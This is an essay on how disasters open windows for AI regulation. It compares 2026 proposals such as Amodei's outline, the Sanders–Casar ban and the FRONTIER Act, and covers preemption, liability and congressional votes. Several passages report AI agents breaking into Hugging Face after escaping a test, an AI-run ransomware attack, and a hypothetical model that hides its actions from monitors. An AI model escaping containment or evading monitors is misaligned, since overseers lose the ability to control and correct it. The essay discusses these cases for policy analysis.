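Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out which lead to new policy. Birkland calls them focusing events, meaning sudden calamities that make both citizens and policymakers pay attention to a problem. Visible harm seems to matter a great deal. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989, the outrage ended a 14-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation, though Congress took another 17 months to finish the law. The accident at Three Mile Island had less concrete results, in Birkland's view, because its effects were intangible and the positions of the two sides in the nuclear debate had already hardened.

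People can also draw different lessons from the same event. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland found that interest groups often mobilize after a disaster, some to draw wider attention to the issue and others to limit that attention.

Attention then fades, often with the problem unsolved. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) called this pattern the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts worry but the public doesn't. The public then discovers the problem with alarm and expects a quick solution. Next, people realize how much they would have to give up for real progress, and their interest declines. Finally, the issue drops into the background, though it can return. Polls on slowing AI may reflect the second stage, since most respondents have not yet had to consider higher prices, worse products or a Chinese lead.

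Downs also noticed that agencies and programs created while public interest is high tend to outlast it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested his idea and found that organizational activity in government peaks with public concern or just after it. A short period of alarm can therefore have a lasting effect if someone uses it to set up an institution.

### Too early to know, too late to change

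David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described another obstacle, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic did not push for stricter laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was clear that AI might one day help someone make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but much less clear what form these risks would take or how to test for them. He feared that a detailed law would make companies spend nearly all their compliance effort on requirements that turned out to matter little, and says Anthropic had seen this happen with its own safety policy. The company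 therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use that evidence to write stricter rules.

This approach gave up part of the period when regulation would have done less economic harm. Anthropic has since taken on huge commitments for computing power, so a law that slows it down would also hurt its suppliers, landlords and investors. In 2023, legislators could instead have given an agency power to examine frontier models and revise the requirements as it learned. That would have avoided a fixed list of rules, but it would have meant trusting officials with broad powers over a technology that few of them understood.

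### What growing capability does to the politics

By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, had shown AI to be a matter of national strategy. He argued that the model, early economic disruption and a public backlash had together made policymakers unusually open to action. *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026) had reported in May that the Trump administration was moving toward mandatory evaluation of frontier models, but the order Trump signed in June made the evaluations voluntary.

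An incident alone doesn't create an opening for regulation. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that by April there were clear signs that models could hack, break confinement and act without human initiative. A ransomware operation called JadePuffer was discovered on 1 July. The security company Sysdig thought it might be the first in which an AI agent ran the whole attack, but even most people in AI policy missed the report.

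Job losses affect far more people but are harder to attribute to AI. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) notes that a leading theory of how problems reach the political agenda focuses on people who organize and name someone responsible, and that diffuse AI harms may lack both organizers and someone to hold responsible. A graduate who can't find work doesn't know whether the cause is AI or an employer's bad year. Unemployment can therefore rise for a long time before anyone proposes a law about the models themselves.

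Developers' warnings about AI carry some weight because the developers profit from it. But the progress that prompts the warnings also makes the companies harder to restrain. Better models bring in revenue that companies can spend on lobbying, and customers who rely on those models have a reason to oppose limits. A model that can break into computer networks alarms legislators, but armed forces want it for that same ability. Amodei himself compares a nation three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. An official who believes this may treat the next incident as a reason to speed up AI development.

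Not all spending is against regulation, since Anthropic spends some of its own money promoting it. Rising AI capability will most likely make openings more frequent and the fight within each one harder.

### Eighteen months at one doubling every four

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* put the doubling time for task length at roughly four months. At that rate, if a law takes 18 months to pass and take effect, task length would double 4.5 times, and AI systems could handle tasks about 23 times as long as when the bill was introduced.

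The four-month figure is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while the average from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months. The table applies each rate to a 16-hour task and counts 40 hours as a working week.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth in task length | What 16 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.6 | 6-fold | 2.4 working weeks |
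| 4 months | 4.5 | 23-fold | 9 working weeks |
| 89 days | 6.2 | 71-fold | 28 working weeks |

METR also calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because it has too few long tasks. So nobody can be sure that the best models still follow any of these trend lines. The tasks are mostly easily checked software work, and a model that handles tasks 23 times as long isn't 23 times as dangerous. But even at the slowest of the three rates, legislators would be writing rules for systems quite different from those they had heard testimony about.

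Eighteen months is a reasonable middle figure for the legislation. California's SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers, took about a year from introduction to taking effect. New York's RAISE Act will take about 22 months. The European Union's AI Act took 40 months from proposal to entry into force, and most of its duties started later. A frightened legislature can finish a law much faster, as Congress did in 1962, but Senator Kefauver had started that process nearly three years earlier.

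### Eight openings since 2023

| Episode | Problem | Ready proposal | Political change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | ChatGPT's success; warnings of catastrophe | Ideas for licensing and testing, but no widely supported bill | Sudden interest from both parties | Biden's executive order; no law from Congress |
| United States, 2024–25 | Fear of burdening companies and losing to China | Repeal of the order | Trump's election | Order revoked; a retreat from oversight |
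| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Possible future catastrophes | A finished bill | Legislature in favor, governor and most large AI companies against | Veto |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | The same risks, and no federal law | An expert panel's recommendations | Support from Anthropic and the governor | Law |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | Differing state AI laws | Up to ten years without enforcement of state AI rules | Opposition from states and some Republicans | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
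| EU high-risk duties, 2025–26 | Missing technical standards; fear of falling behind | A bill to postpone the duties | Greater concern for competitiveness | Delay of up to 16 months |
| New York and Illinois, 2026 | Frontier risks, and no federal law | Transparency bills like SB 53 | Support from Anthropic | RAISE Act in final form; Illinois passed SB 315 |
| United States after the July break-in | AI agents that escaped a test | Competing plans for reporting and testing | Democratic gains in November | Voluntary accord; no federal law by early December |

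In 2023 Congress was very interested in AI but had no single bill to focus on. Altman told a Senate committee that the government should consider licensing powerful models, and senators held closed forums with executives and researchers. That October Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. An executive order needs no votes in Congress, but the next president can cancel it, and Trump did so on his first day in office in January 2025. The following month Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that AI's future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

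California passed a softer AI safety law after its governor vetoed a stricter bill. The first bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, be able to shut their models down and hire outside auditors. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, and Amodei had mixed feelings about it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by size and cost regardless of how they were used. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and they recommended transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, based SB 53 on that recommendation, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it doesn't require a shutdown capability or outside audits.

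The Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws overstates support for state regulation. Republican leaders had put the moratorium into a large budget bill. After Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, the moratorium was clearly going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The vote left states free to legislate, which mattered more than what senators thought of the laws. In December 2025 Trump tried to block state AI laws another way, by ordering the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

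Unlike Washington, Europe already had a bill when ChatGPT appeared. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so legislators could add rules for general-purpose models. After the act passed, its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due to apply in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The EU moved the main date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. If task length kept doubling every four months, it would grow 16-fold during the 16-month delay. The delay took effect on 27 July, six days after OpenAI said publicly that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jordamøn reported that the EU had kept its framework for examining the most powerful models, so the delay weakened rules on how people use AI more than rules on frontier developers.

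The state laws of 2026 followed California's model. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's SB 53, which they did in 2026. Which laws pass depends heavily on the proposals available to officials. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state policy committees, found that industry had disproportionate influence on the committees, which hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. A state that wanted to act quickly could copy a transparency law, but had no comparable model for limiting the pace of development.

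### Four months after the break-in

The July break-in exposed a gap in the laws that had passed. A commentary in Fortune (2026) pointed out that no existing policy on frontier risks would have required OpenAI or Hugging Face to tell the public or any government body about it. SB 53 was in force, but it requires developers to report loss of control over a model only if someone is killed or injured. Its authors had narrowed the reporting duty to make the bill acceptable, and the duty did not cover the first prominent case. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, used the break-in to argue for broader reporting requirements.

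Members of Congress renewed their calls for regulation within days, the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026) reported. By early October, the White House accord had been signed and Trump had created an interagency task force. The 1962 drug story broke at almost the same point in July as the OpenAI story, and by early October of that year the drug law had reached the president's desk.

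Several differences help explain this. Thalidomide injured children, and anyone could see the injuries in a photograph, whereas the break-in's main victim was a technology company. Kefauver had a bill that FDA staff could add to, but in 2026 several plans competed and the president opposed binding limits. The accord may also have let some politicians feel that the problem was being dealt with, as Britain's voluntary committee may have done in the 1960s.

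The window may still be open. Congress took 17 months to pass a law after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, and the same delay would put a law on the break-in in December 2027. The new Congress that meets in January has Democratic majorities in both houses, and Kingdon thought a stalled proposal often needed a change in the balance of power. But 17 months is more than four doublings at the four-month rate, and Amodei feared that a much more dangerous swarm of agents was possible within six to twelve months.

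### Is it safe to wait for a warning shot?

Many people in AI safety hope for a warning shot, a disaster bad enough to frighten governments into regulating AI but small enough to survive. Past disasters led governments to regulate drug safety and oil spills, which gives this hope some support, but critics doubt that the same will happen with AI.

*Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (Nate Soares, 2022) cites the covid pandemic, after which governments did little to restrict risky research on viruses. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum objects that one failure proves little. Societies have responded well in other cases, and the reply lists what helped: a personal threat to decision-makers, sudden harm, available responses, a good political story and influential advisers. The thalidomide disaster had nearly all of these. The July break-in was sudden and made a good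 story, but it threatened few politicians personally, and they had no agreed response available.

People also dispute what such an event means. CEPA, a think tank that studies Europe and the United States, stressed that when Hugging Face tried to use a commercial frontier model during the attack, the model's safety guardrails got in the way. An openly available Chinese model then helped to stop the intrusion. On this reading, hasty rules could delay the models that defenders need. An essay in Lawfare observed that the breach also worked as a product demonstration, because warning that a model is dangerous also advertises its capabilities. The essay did not accuse OpenAI of staging anything, but a legislator who suspects marketing has a reason to put off regulation.

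A frightened legislature may pass the wrong law. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* calls the 1962 drug law "crisis-driven regulatory panic" and criticizes its reliance on animal tests, since thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats or mice. That criticism applies to one part of the law. The requirements for controlled trials and approval before sale have survived for over sixty years, and other countries have adopted similar ones. But badly aimed responses are a real risk for AI. *Will there be warning shots?* argues that a clear disaster would almost certainly come from an AI much weaker than superintelligence, such as one that a terrorist uses to make a biological weapon. Governments might respond by restricting biology tools and laboratory supplies, which could be sensible but would not restrict AI that improves itself.

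In Tan's race model, a warning shot alone changes little because shared harm cancels out. A developer that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's might even speed up to keep the rival from deploying first. Tan expects a warning shot to help only if it is severe enough to make regulators change the payoffs, for instance by making developers pay for the harm they cause.

The most serious objection is that the first unmistakable event may come too late. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) notes that governments have usually adapted to new technology after a catastrophe, and warns that this may not work for AI that pursues its own goals. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers pandemics, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure, and concludes that there may be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. The strength of the objection depends on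 how abruptly AI becomes dangerous. If it happens gradually, there will be more events like the July break-in, and legislators will have several chances to act.

Repeated incidents can make good regulation much more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incident has a 60 percent chance of being clear enough to get attention and a 60 percent chance of coming early enough, and that there is a 50 percent chance that a good proposal is ready and a 50 percent chance that politicians choose it. If these chances are independent, one incident leads to good regulation 9 percent of the time. At least one of ten such incidents would do so about 61 percent of the time, though politicians who ignored nine might well ignore the tenth. Raising the chance of a ready proposal from 50 to 90 percent increases the chance of good regulation after one incident from 9 to 16 percent. Supporters of regulation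 can also prepare a proposal in advance more easily than they can improve the other three chances.

Elmore (2025) makes a similar point about persuasion in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*. She writes that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone" and criticizes colleagues who expect a disaster to bring them easy support. Kingdon likewise thought that even major events rarely hold attention unless they confirm a worry people already have. *Preparing for a warning shot* adds that if the response could be either good or bad, people who prepare may be able to influence which it is.

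Much of the preparation is unfinished. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) still listed as open questions what emergency plan the US government should have and how the world would shut down a capable AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that, before an emergency, governments, AI companies and data center operators develop ways to pause particular AI research jobs. A government with such a plan could act on the day of an incident, while one that started drafting a law that day would probably need another year or two.

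## Which binding rules are proposed, and could they pass?

Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). Only a few would restrict the most capable models, and they differ on how much danger is required before anyone can act. A law on disclosure and audits has a fair chance of passing in 2027, since members of both parties already sponsor one. A legal limit on how fast AI is developed is much less likely, because President Trump opposes slowing AI and could veto it.

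### From published plans to prison sentences

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines a law with five parts, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out in detail. It would apply only to frontier companies:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test for biological, cyber, national security and loss-of-control risks. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
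- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- **Pacing.** The agency would set capability thresholds, and could stop companies from training or deploying models that passed them without matching gains in safety.

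In September Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capability research. The commentator Michael Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the combined powers "close to a license to train". The outline gives no values for the thresholds and doesn't define "much more capable". A company that finished a slightly better model every month could argue that no single model triggered the wait, so a law would have to add up small gains.

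Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman would base the thresholds on perplexity and other tests, but they don't say who would set them or stop a company that ignored them.

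The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, is the strictest proposal. The House version would begin with a pause on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. Companies would then submit plans before development and need approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Superintelligence would remain illegal, as would systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, help design weapons of mass destruction or modify their own functions. Some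 violations could carry up to 20 years in prison.

The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have defined superintelligence in two ways. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, includes only AI that exceeds people in most domains. A model that merely equals people at many kinds of office work might be illegal under the first definition but not the second.

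The main bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and deals with risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a broader draft that the same sponsors circulated in June. That draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, hire licensed auditors every six months and disclose their risk findings before each release. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

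Anthropic privately offered lawmakers its own draft bill in October. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of a disaster that caused losses above $1 billion or left over 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to order the block, and that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development or use.

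| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Strongest power | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | New frontier models; capability thresholds | A qualified agency | Stop training, internal use or release | Frontier companies |
| OpenAI's principles | Capability thresholds | Not stated | Not stated | Frontier developers |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ operations; superintelligence or its precursors | A new federal department | Stop development; seek prison terms | Anyone over the trigger |
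| Obernolte–Trahan June draft | Powerful models and $500 million in revenue | Auditors and a Commerce Department office | Fines | Large developers |
| Anthropic's October draft | Imminent risk of large-scale harm | A federal judge | Suspend release or use | The largest developers |

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would begin testing models before the permanent rules are settled. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, whose text is on Congress.wiki, would give officials 360 days to recommend a system of federal oversight. Officials would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including possible nationalization.

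### One model under five sets of rules

Suppose each proposal is already in force and a company with $5 billion in annual revenue starts training a model on 1 March 2027. Training takes 90 days on the 100,000 chips from the earlier computing example and uses about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company plans to use the model for research from 1 June and release it on 1 September. Early tests show that the model can help skilled attackers find software flaws and sometimes hides its actions from monitors, but nobody expects an attack soon.

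| Rules | Training from 1 March | Research use from 1 June | Release on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's outline | Needs a risk assessment; the agency could stop it | No capability research until 31 July to 30 August | The agency could block it |
| OpenAI's principles | Continues until it reaches a threshold | Hiding from monitors counts against it, but no authority can stop it | Same problem |
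| Sanders–Casar bill, during the pause | Illegal; the run passes 10²⁵ operations on its third day | Never reached | Never reached |
| Obernolte–Trahan June draft | Allowed under a published safety plan | Allowed, with audits every six months | Allowed after disclosure |
| Anthropic's October draft | Allowed | Allowed immediately | Allowed, because the danger isn't imminent |

After the Sanders–Casar pause, the company could submit a plan and start training, but the model could then count as a banned precursor because it hides its actions. That provision might also cover models already on sale, since current models sometimes deceive people.

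Anthropic's October draft and its chief executive's November outline treat the research stage very differently. A model that helps design a more dangerous successor may never pose an imminent threat itself, so a judge applying the October test would have no reason to stop it. The November waiting period would delay the model's research even if no one could show that the model was dangerous.

### Who gains from the rules, and who enforces them?

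David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the companies it regulates. He also blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting start-ups. The economic argument is that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 10 percent of revenue from a company earning $500 million, but less than 0.1 percent from Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The American Conservative suspects such rules may really be aimed at open-source rivals.

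Anthropic's framework, on which its draft is based, would protect the smallest firms by exempting developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A growing company would still face a sudden cost when it crossed either threshold. The Sanders–Casar trigger has no revenue test, so the pause could apply to a start-up that only fine-tuned a large open-weight model.

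The charge of regulatory capture applies less well to the speed limit. Anthropic's own 14-day rule applies to new models that advance the frontier. If Congress used the same test, a company that only caught up with the leader could use its new model for research immediately, while the leader would have to wait.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, worries more about the officials who could shut AI down. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning those officials. Anthropic has reason to take this seriously, because the US government forced it in June to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process, and the October draft requires a judge's approval. This would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, but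 it would also slow the response to an emergency. Congress could let an agency halt a model for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend the halt.

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks companies shouldn't set their own terms. He expects Amodei's proposals to change whenever they get in Anthropic's way. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points to the October draft as evidence. In a statement printed by Common Dreams (2026), he says the draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has supported, and that it did none of the sensible things in the November essay. In October he had called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

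Amodei has promised to make passing as much of his outline as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock proposes testing this promise by writing a strong bill based on Amodei's essay and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it publicly. But even a sincere company might find ways around the rules. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy of its own, and doubts that a law could specify a risk report that is hard to game.

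Supporters of a ban think the November outline would allow too much even if companies obeyed it. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says that nothing in it would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project add that regulators can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, so case-by-case review could give dangerous development official approval. This is a strong objection to blocking training based on predicted capability, because officials would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It applies less to a waiting period, which gives officials time to examine a finished model.

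Even under a ban, officials would have to judge whether a model could deceive people or match them across a broad range of tasks. The Sanders–Casar computing trigger is easier to enforce, but it would also stop many models that pose no great danger. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which favors safeguards, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

### A floor or a ceiling for the states

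Preemption is the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter. Suppose Congress requires an audit every six months and a state requires one every three months. The state can enforce its stricter schedule if the federal rule is a floor, but not if it is a ceiling.

Technology companies want one national standard. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, says conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most. His association estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Around $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. The argument about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier safety than for AI in general, because the state laws on frontier models closely follow California's.

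The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from placing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to its three-year limit on state action, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in that time.

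On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Someone would then have to decide which law is stronger, which is a problem if a state demands faster reports than Congress does but covers fewer kinds of incident. The change also removes much of what the industry would get in return for accepting federal regulation, so the bill could lose Republican votes.

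Amodei now wants a federal law mainly to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reported that in 2025 he opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". But Anthropic's October draft bill would have overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. It is unclear which position the company's lobbyists now support.

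### Can a company that follows the rules still be sued?

Liability law makes companies pay for harm after it happens. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they met every federal requirement. A company might argue that its compliance shows it was careful enough, but compliance would not be an automatic defense.

Without that rule, a company would have little reason to fix a danger that the regulations missed. The threat of lawsuits can also take effect sooner than a new law, because courts can apply existing principles to new products. Companies could reply that they can't know in advance what a jury will consider reasonable, and that following official safety rules should count in their favor. Courts could treat compliance as evidence of care without treating it as conclusive.

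Liability alone would also do too little to deter the largest disasters. A company with $200 billion can pay only a fifth of a $1 trillion loss, and nobody can compensate people for extinction. A victim may struggle to prove which model caused the harm, or what the developer should have done differently. Amodei therefore wants regulation as well as liability. The FRONTIER Act's original text protects state laws that apply to everyone, which would probably include ordinary negligence law, though that depends on the final wording.

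### The votes in Washington

Republicans control both chambers of the outgoing Congress, which sits until early January. Any bill it hasn't passed by then expires and must be reintroduced. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. By early December, the best prospect was the annual defense bill, which might include new chip export controls. Democrats have little reason to rush a frontier safety law through before they take over.

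From January, Democrats will hold a 56 to 44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 of the House's 435 seats. These later counts, from Lau and colleagues, are higher than those available just after the election. The table assumes that everyone votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
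| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At most 31 |

Every Democrat who defects adds one to the number of Republicans needed in the Senate. Finding four Republicans is possible. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect customers from data centers' energy costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But protecting people from higher electricity bills is much easier for a Republican to support than slowing the country's leading AI companies.

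Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. The Sanders–Casar bill would require such licensing, and Amodei's proposed powers to block models would resemble it. Audits are closer to what Trump has accepted, since he signed the White House accord that asks companies to hire outside auditors. He might not sign a law making audits compulsory, but doing so would be a smaller reversal than accepting licensing.

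Congress can pressure a president by attaching a safety rule to the defense bill or a spending bill, so that he would have to veto the whole package to stop it. It can also avoid the Senate's 60-vote requirement through budget reconciliation, but that procedure excludes measures that have little to do with federal money. A reconciliation bill could more easily fund an agency to examine models than impose a 90-day waiting period, and Trump could still veto it.

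Not all Republicans share his view. Hawley wants federal testing, Obernolte sponsors the main framework bill, and Fiefia wants states to keep some of the power the administration is trying to take from them. The three favor oversight more than a slower pace of development.

Democrats disagree about how far to go. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants a pause and a ban on superintelligence to top the agenda on the first day, while Trahan is revising a bill based on disclosure and audits. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the ban as unlikely to pass in the outgoing Congress. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, but Trump could still veto it even if Democratic leaders brought it to a vote.

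The new leaders also have to decide which committees will write the law. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, had not ruled out a special AI panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

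If the parties bargain, the most likely result is a law on testing, disclosure and incident reports, with some compromise over state powers. A limit on the speed of AI development would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican defections to override his veto. Another serious accident could bring about either. Otherwise, the limit's best chance may come after his term ends in January 2029.

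### What agencies and states can do alone

The administration can already restrain AI companies, as its June order to Anthropic shows. Agencies can also set safety conditions for the AI systems they buy. But the Pentagon banned Anthropic in February, so companies may fear that officials will use these powers to settle political disputes. A future administration could also drop any condition that rests only on the president's orders.

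The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The FTC can act against companies that mislead customers, which could include a developer that advertised safeguards it didn't use. It can demand documents and, if it finds violations, seek orders that bind particular companies. It has no general authority to decide how quickly the industry may improve its models.

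In July the FTC also proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI laws that conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the commission lacks that authority. Trump has also ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws, so any state that limited the pace of AI development could expect a lawsuit.

States may still act before Congress. Democrats will hold 30 governorships in 2027, their first majority since 2011, and they gained full control of six more state governments. Fiefia plans to bring back his Utah bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Amodei says his principles are meant for states as well as Congress.

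California would have the most influence, because several leading developers are headquartered there. It could require those companies to log how they use new models and to wait before using them to build successors. A state without a major developer could regulate model sales to its residents but would have trouble controlling research elsewhere. Even California couldn't easily stop a company from moving its research to another state, and unless the law also covered sales, the company could still sell the finished model to Californians.
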